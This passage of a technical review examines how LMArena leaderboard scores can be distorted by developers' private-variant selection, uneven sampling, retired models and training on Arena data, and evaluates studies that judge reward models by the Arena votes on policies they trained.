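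Developers can still discard a disappointing result, but only before the model is released. Once a model is public, Arena will not pause or end its test at the developer's request, and it publishes the score when the test is complete.

Private variants can also appear in up to 80% of the site's battles. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, and the rest must include at least one public model.

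The main protection against inflated scores is the preliminary label. In its reply to the paper, LMArena promised to mark scores as provisional until a model had received 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers any model that Arena tested anonymously before its release, but it requires only "enough fresh votes" and gives no number.

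It is unclear from the rules whether votes from before the release still count once the label comes off. LMArena wrote that the bias fades as fresh votes accumulate, which suggests that they do. In that case, a model with 2,000 votes from before its release and 2,000 from after would keep half of its inflation. If it was the best of 27 identical variants, that would be about 8 points. After 18,000 fresh votes, less than 2 points would remain. Arena could avoid the problem by leaving out the earlier votes, but a precise score would then take longer.

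Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing the scores of all tested variants and setting a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time for each developer. They also wanted developers to disclose how many variants they had tested before a launch. The 2026 rules include none of these measures. Arena did adopt a related recommendation about retired models, and has kept a public list of them since June 2025.

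The requested limit would reduce the effect of choosing the best score but not remove it. When t and s are both 10 points, the best of three variants is still about 12 points above the average, compared with 28 points for the best of 27. Half of those 12 points are inflation. A limit on variants tested at the same time would also have to cover the total number for each release, because a developer could otherwise test them in batches.

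Disclosure would do more to help readers interpret a score. Arena first responded publicly to the paper by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that this leaves the central problem unsolved, because a company can choose which model to release after seeing all the scores. He asked for a footnote to each leading score, giving the number of variants the company had tested and the scores of those it did not release.

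Such a footnote would let readers estimate both parts of the effect. The number of variants gives c(N), the vote counts give the error s, and the scores of the unreleased variants show roughly how much the versions differed.

Outsiders cannot reconstruct these numbers from the data Arena publishes. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, as amended in 2025, the company planned to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard but label any model that had never appeared there as "anonymous". Readers therefore cannot tell how many versions the developer had to choose from, even though fresh votes can correct the released model's score.

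## Uneven sampling, retired models and access to Arena data

Arena decides how often each model appears in battles and when to retire it. In early 2025 it treated models very unequally in both respects. This can distort the scores and gives some developers far more of the prompts that Arena's visitors write.

### How often each model appeared

A model's sampling rate is the share of a day's battles in which it appears. Singh and colleagues estimated these rates from the about 150 battles a day that their script collected, and reported each developer's highest daily rate for any single model.

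| Developer | Model | Battles with the model | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma (private variant) | 52 of 152 | 34.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34.0% |
| xAI | anonymous-test (private variant) | 22 of 100 | 22.0% |
| Meta | gaia (private variant) | 27 of 151 | 17.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 of 179 | 16.2% |
| Reka | margherita-plain (private variant) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

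With samples this small, Reka's true rate that day could have been anywhere from about 1% to 8%, and OpenAI's from 25% to 44%, so chance can't explain the gap. But comparing maximum rates favors developers with many models. Google had about 25 in the sample and Reka had one, so Google had many more opportunities to record an unusually high daily rate.

The peaks also tend to reflect launches. GPT-4.5 reached 34% on 28 February, the day after the date in its name, and Arena's policy at the time gave extra battles to new models and to those in the top ten. Older models from the same large companies appeared much less often, with GPT-4o-mini never exceeding 4.4% and Claude 3 Opus never exceeding 1.7%. Still, not every new model had a high rate, since Reka's model was an unreleased variant too.

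LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. Reka's rate was close to an even share. Singh and colleagues found roughly 60 public models in text battles over the three months. With two models per battle, an even split among 60 models would put each in 2 out of 60 battles, or 3.3%.

Arena has since changed how it samples models. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), a public model's chance of appearing rose with its score and with the width of its confidence interval. Under Arena's current rules, public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments to protect the leaderboard and the user experience. Singh and colleagues had wanted a different method, which Arena's founders proposed in 2024 and which would favor the pairings whose next vote reduces uncertainty the most.

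### What reweighting can repair

In both versions of the rules, Arena claims that scores stay unbiased no matter how it sets these chances, because the regression reweights the battles. Since July 2025, according to Arena's changelog, a battle's weight has been inversely proportional to how often such battles appear.

Suppose model A meets B in 900 battles and C in 100. In an unweighted fit, the battles against B largely determine A's score. To make both pairings count equally, each battle against C needs nine times the weight of a battle against B. This makes A's score less precise, because the 1,000 battles then provide about as much information on A as 360 equally weighted ones would. Arena therefore warned that the new weights would widen the confidence intervals and produce more ties in rank.

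If every model has one fixed strength, as Bradley-Terry assumes, unequal sampling affects only the precision of the estimates, because model A's results against B and against C imply the same strength. If those results imply different strengths, A's score is an average over its opponents, and the weights determine how much each opponent counts. Reweighting can keep that average the same when Arena changes its sampling, but it can't give A a single strength that holds against every opponent.

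Arena's votes depart from the assumption. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024. In one comparison, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive battles, but their results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%. On the Arena scale, the 70B model's lead is 105 points in direct battles and 73 points when inferred from shared opponents.

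Across the whole data set, the same gap in strength affected the log-odds 1.37 times as much when the two models were versions of one model as when they were unrelated. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. One explanation is that near-copies share most of their quirks, so voters judge mostly on the few details in which one is better.

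Bakshi and colleagues checked whether extra battles around a model's launch could have caused this. The factor for versions of one model stayed at 1.36 when they gave each model a separate score for every week, and it rose to 1.64 when they dropped each model's first four weeks.

Correcting for the effect hardly changed the ranking. Models moved by 2.2 points on average, and none moved by more than 8, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. A single strength score per model is therefore a good enough approximation for leaderboard readers where this effect is concerned.

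The approximation is worse for a developer comparing policies trained from the same starting model, since these are near-copies too. Their Arena scores would probably understate how often the better one wins a direct battle. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes measured the win rate between two related models to within about 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, however many were collected.

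### Retired models

Singh and colleagues counted 205 of 243 public models as silently retired. These models had averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired.

The paper's count of 205 silently retired models seems to include models that Arena had officially listed as retired. The paper reports that 64% of the silently retired models were open, which would be 131 out of 205, but the whole data set had only 124 open models. According to the appendix, Arena had officially retired 30% of the proprietary models and 2.4% of the open-weight ones. Excluding those leaves about 167 silently retired models, which is still more than two-thirds of all public models. 64% of 167 is 107, which fits the other figures. Counting both kinds of retirement, Arena had retired 80% of proprietary models and between 88% and 89% of open ones.

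Arena keeps a retired model's old battles in the regression. It explained in August 2025 that these battles still help to measure the remaining models, and it began including them in the vote totals it displays. Keeping them in the regression is sound if each model's strength is the same for every prompt. If strength varies with the prompt, an old battle reflects the prompts of its time, whatever weight the regression gives it.

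Singh and colleagues simulated this problem with four invented models, A to D, and two kinds of task. Most of the first 1,000 battles use Task 1, and most of the next 1,000 use Task 2. On Task 1, D beats B 10% of the time and C 30% of the time. On Task 2, it beats B 80% of the time and C 90% of the time. In one scenario all four models stay to the end, and in the other D retires halfway. Retiring D moves A and D down the ranking and B and C up.

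A simplified version of the simulation shows why, and whether reweighting would help. In this version, the first half uses only Task 1 and the second half only Task 2, all available pairings are equally common, and a tie counts as half a win. The table gives the resulting scores, in points above or below the average of the four models.

| Model | No retirement | D retired halfway | D retired, pairings weighted equally |
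|---|---|---|---|
| A | +40 | +52 | +35 |
| B | +31 | +74 | +91 |
| C | −44 | +6 | +7 |
| D | −26 | −133 | −133 |

When D is retired before Task 2, its record covers only the task it is bad at. B's 90% win rate against D still counts, and B is never compared with D on Task 2, where B would usually lose. B therefore overtakes A in the ranking, and C overtakes D.

Reweighting increases B's lead over A from 22 points to 56 instead of restoring the original order. It gives the most weight to the rarest battles, which are now D's old battles on Task 1.

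The ranking without retirement is an average over both periods, though Singh and colleagues treat it as the true one. On Task 2 alone, the order would be A, D, B, C. The full-history ranking would therefore also mislead someone choosing a model for current prompts, though less than the ranking with D retired would.

The simulation shows that retiring models can reorder a ranking, but not how often this happens on Arena. The invented models are extreme, since D's advantage over C changes by more than 500 points between the two tasks, far more than a change in Arena's prompts is likely to cause.

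Those prompts have changed considerably, though. In the data Singh and colleagues examined, the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but had fallen to 6.2% by January 2025. A model that was unusually good at Russian but retired in 2023 would have received few Russian prompts, so its rating would have reflected little of that strength.

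### Why the comparisons must stay connected

Retirement would cause a more basic problem if it left groups of models with no battles between them. The Bradley-Terry fit has a unique solution only under a condition that Ford proved in 1957 and that *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates in terms of a graph. The graph has an arrow from each model to every model it has beaten at least once, and the condition is that a path of arrows leads from every model to every other.

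The condition can fail in two ways. If two groups of models have never battled each other, we can add 100 points to every model in one group without changing any prediction about the recorded battles, so we can't use the votes to compare the groups. If the groups have battled but one side won every time, a larger gap between them always fits the votes better, so the estimated gap grows without limit. Reweighting fixes neither problem because it can't add the missing battles or wins.

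In another simulation, Singh and colleagues ran 2,000 battles between seven models whose true scores ranged from 1,000 to 1,450. The fitted ranking was correct when every model could be paired with every other, but it misplaced four of the seven when each could be paired with only some of the others.

They describe the second set of comparisons as both sparse and disconnected, which are different problems. Sparse comparisons make the scores noisy, which the confidence intervals should reflect. If the comparisons are disconnected, the votes contain no information about how the groups compare, so any ranking across them depends on how the software handles the missing comparisons.

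Arena's comparisons are unlikely to become disconnected. Old battles stay in the fit, and every battle includes at least one public model, so new models keep being compared with established ones. A more realistic risk is that a model from 2023 and one from 2026 are linked only through a chain of other models. If each link rests on 1,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 11 points for one link and about 22 for a chain of four.

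### Who receives the prompts

Every battle sends the user's prompt to two models. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees all the prompts sent to that model. Under the policy that Singh and colleagues describe, if another company hosted the model, the developer had to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data from its model's battles.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates each developer's share of Arena data from the leaderboard's battle counts between January 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. A group of 83 open-weight models, which often have restrictive licenses, received 29.7% in total, and another 41 models with permissive open-source licenses received 8.9%. Private variants can add to a developer's share. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three.

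LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% by its own count and that the paper had left out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, only about two percentage points less, so the dispute was mainly about which models to call open.

These totals also depend on how many models each group had. Dividing them by the number of models gives about 0.52% of the data for the average proprietary model, 0.36% for the average open-weight model and 0.22% for the average open-source model. The average proprietary model therefore received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight one. OpenAI's and Google's shares were large partly because they had many models on the site.

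### Training on Arena data

Old prompts are useful to a developer because users often repeat them. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-prompt conversations that Cohere's models received between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing repeats reduced a month's prompts by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-identical prompts.

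Arena removes some of these repeats before it computes the scores. The July 2025 changelog describes a filter that limits the votes kept for the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which discards about 10% of all votes. This reduces the benefit of memorizing the most popular questions, but prompts that recur only occasionally would pass the filter.

To see how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, using the same amount of training for each. They took 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena battles and the rest from Cohere's own collection of instructions, math, code and multilingual tasks. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, where GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and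 professional knowledge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the MMLU score did not improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit of Arena data is specific to Arena. They consider their estimate conservative because large companies probably have 5 to 10 times as much of this data.

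LMArena replied that the experiment isn't evidence about Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of voters. LMArena is right that the 112% can't be read as a gain in votes. But Arena's own team published ArenaHard, whose model rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, so some of the gain would probably carry over to real votes. We can't say how much, because a test that ranks ordinary models well may overrate a model trained on the same kind of prompts.

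It is also unclear what the model learned. Arena battles contain answers from many companies' models, and imitating these could make a small model's answers more helpful, or just longer and more polished, on any chat prompt. Isolating the value of Arena's prompts would have required a comparison model trained on similar conversations from another source. The MMLU results don't settle this either, because a model can become a much better assistant without learning more of the facts that a multiple-choice test covers.

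The experiment gives a reason for caution when comparing reward models. If a developer trains one policy on Arena prompts and another on different prompts, the first may score higher on Arena even if its reward model is no better. A reward model trained on Arena votes may also have an advantage on Arena that it would not have with other users.

### Several votes in one conversation

Since its May 2025 redesign, Arena has also let users keep chatting after a vote and then vote again. The two models drawn for the next vote both receive the winning answer as part of the conversation history. After a tie, each new model continues from the answer on its own side.

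LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, released with 140,000 conversations in July 2025, examines how later votes in the same conversation affect scores. About 70% of the votes were the first in their conversation, but one conversation had 118 votes, and every vote counts towards the ranking. Including the later votes lowered the scores of every Gemini model and of some others, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and raised the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

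The drop for Gemini models was smaller when the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. LMArena suggests that these models work better when they continue from text written by their own family. But the users in those conversations had just preferred a Gemini answer, so they may have liked Gemini's style more than other users did. Choosing the earlier answer at random, regardless of which one the user preferred, would help separate the two explanations.

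In either case, a model's chance of winning depends partly on which model answered before it. LMArena treats Claude's gains as a sign of strength in longer conversations, which is a real merit. But the score then also depends on how long people keep chatting, which a change to the website can affect.

### Votes from direct chats

In May 2026, Arena also began counting votes from direct chats. According to its FAQ, these chats normally involve no voting, but since March the site had been turning some of them into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena uses only the decisive votes from these battles. It expected the additional votes to narrow the confidence intervals and said it would gradually add those already collected since March.

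These battles tend to involve longer and harder prompts, with more coding and more detailed instructions. A model that handles such prompts well could therefore gain points even if neither the model nor the voters' tastes had changed.

Arena added two columns to the regression to correct for biases in these votes. The first marks battles that began as direct chats, so its coefficient can account for the left-hand model's extra advantage in those battles. The second marks whether a model comes from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. If its coefficient were 0.1, for example, the regression would predict a matching model's results as if it were 17 points stronger, but would not count those points towards its score. The changelog does not give the actual coefficients.

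Correcting for position is easy to justify, because being on the left does not make an answer better. Whether to correct for the same-company advantage is harder to judge. Someone who opens a direct chat with Claude may have chosen it because they like how Claude models write, and a later blind vote for another Claude model could reflect the same preference. There is still good reason to remove the advantage from a general ranking, because otherwise companies whose models people often pick for direct chats would benefit from it more often.

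For three policies trained by one developer, the same-company bias should largely cancel out. When Arena compares two of them, both come from the same company, and all three should benefit about equally often against outside models if Arena tests them during the same weeks.

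## Reward models judged by Arena votes on the policies they trained

In September 2024, Frick, Li and colleagues, a Berkeley group that included members of the Arena team, ran the first published experiment to judge reward models by Arena votes. They trained nine copies of one language model, each with a different reward model, and let Arena's visitors vote on the resulting models (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024).

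Training a policy for every candidate reward model costs too much for routine use, so the group built a cheaper benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They used the nine policies to find out which of its measures predict votes. One part of PPE measures how often a reward model agrees with the voter in 16,038 Arena battles between 20 well-known models. The other measures whether a reward model scores correct answers higher, using 2,555 prompts from tests of math, science, code, general knowledge and instruction following, each with 32 answers that a program has checked.

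### From nine reward models to nine policies

All nine policies started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. The reward models were popular, recent and general-purpose, and all scored high on RewardBench, an older benchmark. Frick and colleagues expected such models to be the hardest to tell apart.

They took 7,000 prompts from Arena battles and 1,000 from tests of math and general knowledge. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and every reward model scored the same 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became its "chosen" answer. The "rejected" answer came from a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for all nine reward models. If the draw was 11, for example, the answer each reward model ranked eleventh became its rejected one.

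Each reward model thus produced its own list of 8,000 pairs. Frick and colleagues trained a policy on each list, using direct preference optimization (DPO) with the same settings every time. DPO makes a language model more likely to write the chosen answer and less likely to write the rejected one.

With DPO, the reward model does all its scoring before training starts, so it never scores the new answers that the policy learns to write. The policy therefore has little opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This experiment only weakly tests for such exploitation, which is one of the main reasons for judging reward models by their policies. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that other training methods may lead to different results.

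The policies were in Arena from 10 to 16 September 2024, together with three unmodified Llama models. Arena compared models only within this group, sampling pairs evenly, and collected 12,190 votes, or about 2,032 battles per model. (The paper mentions 13 models in one place but lists 12, and the average fits 12.) The main scores come from a Bradley-Terry fit without style control. An appendix gives a second set, adjusted for length and markdown.

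| Reward model | Arena score | Adjusted score | Agreement with votes | Correct answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1,216 | 1,209 | 66.6% | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1,209 | 1,203 | 64.6% | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B | 1,204 | 1,201 | 62.1% | 60% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1,200 | 1,197 | 59.1% | 64% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1,189 | 1,185 | 60.6% | 61% |
| None (starting model) | 1,178 | 1,177 | – | – |
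| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1,176 | 1,171 | 62.4% | 61% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 1,173 | 1,170 | 56.6% | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B | 1,173 | 1,170 | 61.0% | 63% |
| Nemotron-340B | 1,172 | 1,170 | 59.3% | 61% |

The Arena scores are for the policies, and the last two columns describe the reward models. Each Arena score has a 95% interval of about ±10 points.

The best policy led the starting model by 38 points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of decisive votes. Four of the nine policies showed no measurable gain from training with a highly rated reward model. They scored slightly below the starting model, but the differences are well within the error. Larger reward models did not help much either, since the largest one, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

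### Which measures predicted the votes

Frick and colleagues found that the best predictor was accuracy, the share of individual Arena votes that a reward model gets right. They report a correlation of 0.77 with the policies' scores as the benchmark's overall result, but don't specify in their conclusion which measure it refers to. Their published figures can be used to calculate the correlation separately for several measures. The last column leaves out the two Athene reward models.

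| Measure of the reward model | Correlation, nine policies | Approximate 95% interval | Correlation, seven policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with individual votes | 0.71 | 0.08 to 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Correct answer preferred, all five tests | 0.60 | −0.10 to 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Correct answer preferred, math test only | 0.75 | 0.17 to 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Agreement with Arena's ranking of 20 models | −0.05 | −0.69 to 0.63 | −0.62 |
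| Agreement with votes for the shorter answer | −0.36 | −0.82 to 0.40 | −0.59 |

The correlation for agreement with votes also depends on the prompts. It ranges from 0.57 on math prompts to 0.79 on coding prompts.

For the measure in the fourth row, Frick and colleagues had each reward model judge the battles between the 20 models, ranked the models by its judgments, and compared the result with the ranking from the votes. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Gemma-27B came closest to the vote ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Yet it had the lowest agreement with individual votes, and the policy trained with it scored no higher than the starting model.

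Both can be true because a ranking of 20 models averages many judgments about each model, so random mistakes largely cancel out. In training, however, the reward model chooses between answers that the same language model wrote to the same prompt, and every mistake goes into the training data. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training, and rank correlation to choose a judge for ranking models.

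*CHARM* (2025), which presents a method for calibrating reward models with Arena scores, assumes that an ideal reward model's scores should correlate strongly with the Arena scores of the models that wrote the answers. That may well be true of an ideal reward model, but nothing in the results for the nine policies suggests that a closer match makes a reward model better for training.

RewardBench was even worse at predicting the policies' Arena scores. It has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer, and measures how often a reward model picks the better one. Across the nine reward models, Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and the Arena scores of the policies trained with them.

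The choice of reward models may partly explain the negative correlation. All nine had done well on RewardBench, so their scores differed little, and such small differences are often noise. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), who built its successor, found signs of this, as scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those the team had trained itself. With only nine policies, even a correlation of −0.6 could be due to chance. The result is therefore better evidence that RewardBench no longer separated the leading reward models than that a high score makes a reward model worse.

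### What nine policies can establish

The intervals in the table are wide because they depend on the number of policies, not the number of votes. For agreement with votes, the interval runs from almost no relation to a nearly perfect one. A correlation between nine pairs of numbers must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The nine scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and the voting error in each is about 5, so voting error accounts for less than a tenth of the variance and more votes would hardly have made the correlation more precise. Testing more reward models would have helped a great deal. With 40 of them, the same correlation of 0.71 would have had a confidence interval from 0.51 to 0.83.

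The result also depends heavily on the two Athene reward models, which agreed most with votes and produced the two best policies. Without them, the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.28, with an interval from −0.60 to 0.85. Four of the paper's authors had also worked on Athene. Voters could not have favored these policies on purpose, because they did not know which reward model had been used to train the policy behind each answer. But if Athene's developers had Arena's users in mind when they chose its training data, the two models would do well both at agreeing with votes and at producing policies that voters prefer.

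Frick and colleagues' main chart also covers many comparisons. It shows 74 correlations, from five measures on five tests of correctness and seven measures on seven categories of Arena prompts. If none of these measures had any real relation to the votes, about two of the 74 would still exceed 0.67 by chance. The highest of many correlations is likely to be too high for the same reason that the best score among many private variants is. This applies even more to the paper's highest figure, 0.80, which Frick and colleagues got by scoring each reward model mainly on its weakest categories, after trying every setting between the weakest category and the strongest. Their suggestion that a policy can exploit any weak area of its reward model is plausible, but it needs a test on new policies.

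The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. The Arena experiment trained one policy per reward model, and a second run with different random choices might have produced a better or worse one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which compares reward models by the reward their policies earn from another model, averages three training runs for each combination of reward model and starting policy. Two or three runs per reward model in the Arena experiment would have shown how much of a 20-point gap between policies comes from variation between runs.

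### Sampling, selection and style

The design handles uneven sampling well. All the policies faced the same opponents in the same week, and none was removed early. Most were also near-copies of each other. Bakshi and colleagues found that, for near-copies, votes against outside models understate the better model's lead, but here the near-copies were compared directly, so that problem hardly arises. However, the scores are weak evidence of how the policies would do against models from other companies.

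Frick and colleagues report one policy for each reward model, all trained with the same settings, so choosing the most popular of several privately tested versions did not inflate the scores either.

An effect of style is harder to rule out. The paper reports no figures for the length or formatting of the policies' answers, but style control lowered the policies' scores by two to seven points and the starting model's by only one, which suggests that training made the answers somewhat longer or more formatted. The two Athene policies lost the most. Still, the order of the policies hardly changed, and the best one kept 32 points of its 38-point lead over the starting model. The correlation between the reward models' agreement with votes and the policies' scores fell only from 0.71 to 0.66.

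On this evidence, length and markdown explain only a small part of the differences between the nine. The adjustment may miss some of the effect, because a fit with few models can attribute the effect of a policy's consistent style to its strength. It also leaves out tone, which Arena did not yet measure.

Style can matter much more when the policies differ more. In *RSI Arena*, ten AI agents each trained a policy from the same base model, using data and methods they chose themselves, and people then voted on the policies in a separate arena. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Style control moved one policy up by 91 points and another down by 66, and reduced the spread of the ten from 365 points to 208. Developers who compare reward models can therefore learn a lot from calculating the rankings both with and without style control. The two rankings nearly agreed in Frick and colleagues'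 experiment, but in an experiment like *RSI Arena* the choice between them could decide which reward model looks best.

### The same voters on both sides

PPE's 16,038 battles and the votes on the nine policies both come from Arena. Using the same kind of voter for the benchmark and the policy scores is a problem even in a carefully run comparison. Most of the training prompts also come from Arena, from the same pool of 50,000 battles as the benchmark. Frick and colleagues state that their math and general knowledge prompts do not appear in PPE, but they do not say whether the 7,000 Arena prompts do. If they drew the two samples independently, about a third or more of those prompts would also be in the benchmark.

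It is unclear how many people cast both benchmark votes and votes on the policies. The paper gives 6,120 as the number of people behind the benchmark votes and also as the estimated number behind the policy votes. The figure fits the policy votes, which averaged 1.99 per person, so its use for the benchmark may be a copying error. The overlap matters less than the voters' tastes, because two separate groups of Arena visitors would cause the same problem if they liked the same things.

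Suppose two reward models are equally good at recognizing accurate and useful answers, but one also favors a confident tone. If Arena's voters like confidence, that reward model will agree with more of the benchmark's votes. It will also train a more confident policy, which will win more battles. The benchmark will have predicted the winner correctly, but because of tone rather than substance. Across many reward models that favor confidence to different degrees, the correlation between benchmark scores and Arena results could be high even if all of them judged substance equally well.

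This matters if a developer treats the correlation as evidence that reward models that agree more with Arena votes are better in general, including for other users or for tasks where accuracy matters most. It does not matter if the developer only wants to please Arena's visitors.

PPE's correctness tests provide a partial check, because a program rather than voters decides which answers are right. Results on these tests have a correlation of 0.60 with the policies' scores, which suggests that the voters were not responding to style alone. Frick and colleagues report that this correlation did not change when they used style-adjusted scores, whereas the correlation for agreement with votes weakened slightly. However, the correlation for correctness also falls to 0.29 without the Athene models. The math test still has a correlation of 0.58 without those models, but that figure is based on only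 seven policies and is the highest of five tests.

The second stage of *RSI Arena* shows what can happen when voters' choices go directly into training. Each agent received 213 to 276 battles involving its own policy, along with the votes, and had three more days to improve it. In a new round of voting, eight of the ten policies came closer to a reference model from Nvidia, with a median gain of 28 points after style control. On benchmarks, the median policy closed only another 2% of the gap between the base model and the reference. Policies that gained more in the voting did not tend to gain more on benchmarks (rank correlation of −0.19).

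We would expect this if the agents had learned the voters' tastes, but also if they had made the policies more helpful in ways that benchmarks don't measure. The policy that gained most went from 207 points behind the reference to 35 behind, and its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. An answer of 61 tokens is often too short to be useful, so voters probably had good reason to prefer the new version. The experiment also had no comparison group of agents that got three extra days without the votes, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training.

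A better test of a benchmark would use different groups of people, such as Arena voters to build the benchmark and the intended users to judge the policies. If benchmark scores still correlated with the votes on the policies, shared taste would be a less likely explanation.

### Testing reward models without votes

Another way to avoid the overlap is to judge policies by tasks with known answers. Malik and colleagues did this for *RewardBench 2*, which has 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic and questions with several right answers. On most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts come from real chatbot conversations and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks.

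The researchers first compared reward models' benchmark scores with their performance in best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several answers and a reward model picks one. A model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, including math, code and factual questions, and 113 reward models each chose among them. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. The confidence interval is about 0.82 to 0.91, but the true uncertainty is larger because many of the reward models were closely related.

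A high correlation is not surprising here, since both tasks consist of picking a good answer from a short list. Training is a harder test because the reward model has to keep scoring new answers as the policy changes. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced policies that averaged about 60. Benchmark scores could therefore be used to identify poor reward models but not to rank the good ones.

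The leveling off may partly result from reporting each reward model's best checkpoint over a range of training settings, which gives a weaker reward model several chances to match a stronger one. A developer who can do only one training run may see larger differences between reward models.

They also found that some reward models with top benchmark scores produced poor policies. This happened when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages, even if they shared a base model. For example, a reward model built on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 was a poor match for a policy that started from Tulu 3, which was trained from the same Llama base. It also happened when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe instead of downloading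 the model.

The Arena experiment shows no sign of the same pattern. Judging by its name, Skywork-Llama-8B was built on a version of Llama 3.1 8B, as was the starting model, but the policy trained with it was no better than the starting model. InternLM2-7B, which is not based on Llama, produced the third-best policy. The training method may explain the difference. In the Arena experiment, the reward models only had to sort answers the starting model had already written, whereas PPO uses them to score answers the policy writes during training.

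Four of the nine reward models, or close relatives of them, also appear in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025). That study used them to train the same Llama model but evaluated the policies on three automatic tests, all judged by an AI model. One of the tests, WildBench, uses real chat prompts. The table below compares the study's results with the Arena scores.

| Reward model | Arena score | ArenaHard | AlpacaEval | WildBench |
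|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 1,204 | 45.3 | 48.6 | 19.9 |
| None (starting model) | 1,178 | 42.3 | 23.7 | −0.9 |
| Skywork 8B | 1,176 | 39.8 | 50.0 | 20.8 |
| Skywork 27B | 1,173 | 39.2 | 50.6 | 19.5 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1,173 | 37.3 | 51.7 | 30.7 |

ArenaHard, a test from Arena's own team, ranks the five models in the same order as the votes did. AlpacaEval ranks the four trained policies in exactly the opposite order and scores all of them far above the starting model. ArenaHard and the votes clearly agree only that InternLM2-7B came first, because the last four Arena scores are too close to rank. The comparison is also limited because the policies came from separate training runs. Still, the table shows that replacing voters with an automatic judge does not settle which reward model is best, since the answer can depend on the judge.

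*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether benchmarks can identify the reward models that best adapt to individual users. Reward model rankings from a benchmark built on Arena data had a rank correlation of 0.03 with the results of PPO training, compared with 0.37 for the study's own benchmark. All the published rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, which is what six reward models would produce. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

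### When voters preferred the shorter, plainer answer

Arena votes can also reveal a reward model's bias toward length and formatting if the test uses only battles in which that bias leads to the wrong choice. Liu, Miao and colleagues built such a test, Arena-StyleConflict, for *BIASREDUCER* (September 2026), a paper on correcting reward models. From the 140,000 conversations Arena released in 2025, they kept English battles with a single prompt, no code and a clear winner. They then selected battles in which the voter chose the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much markdown. The final test has 1,000 pairs.

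| Reward model | Original | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20.3% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9% | 39.7% |
| GRM-8B | 34.1% | 45.2% |
| GRM-3B | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| InternLM2-7B | 50.7% | 69.6% |
| Average | 32.8% | 50.8% |

On these pairs, four of the five reward models did much worse than chance, usually preferring the longer answer that the voter had rejected. The correction changes only the last step of a reward model, which turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. It reduces the influence of features such as length, formatting and confidence without retraining the rest of the model.

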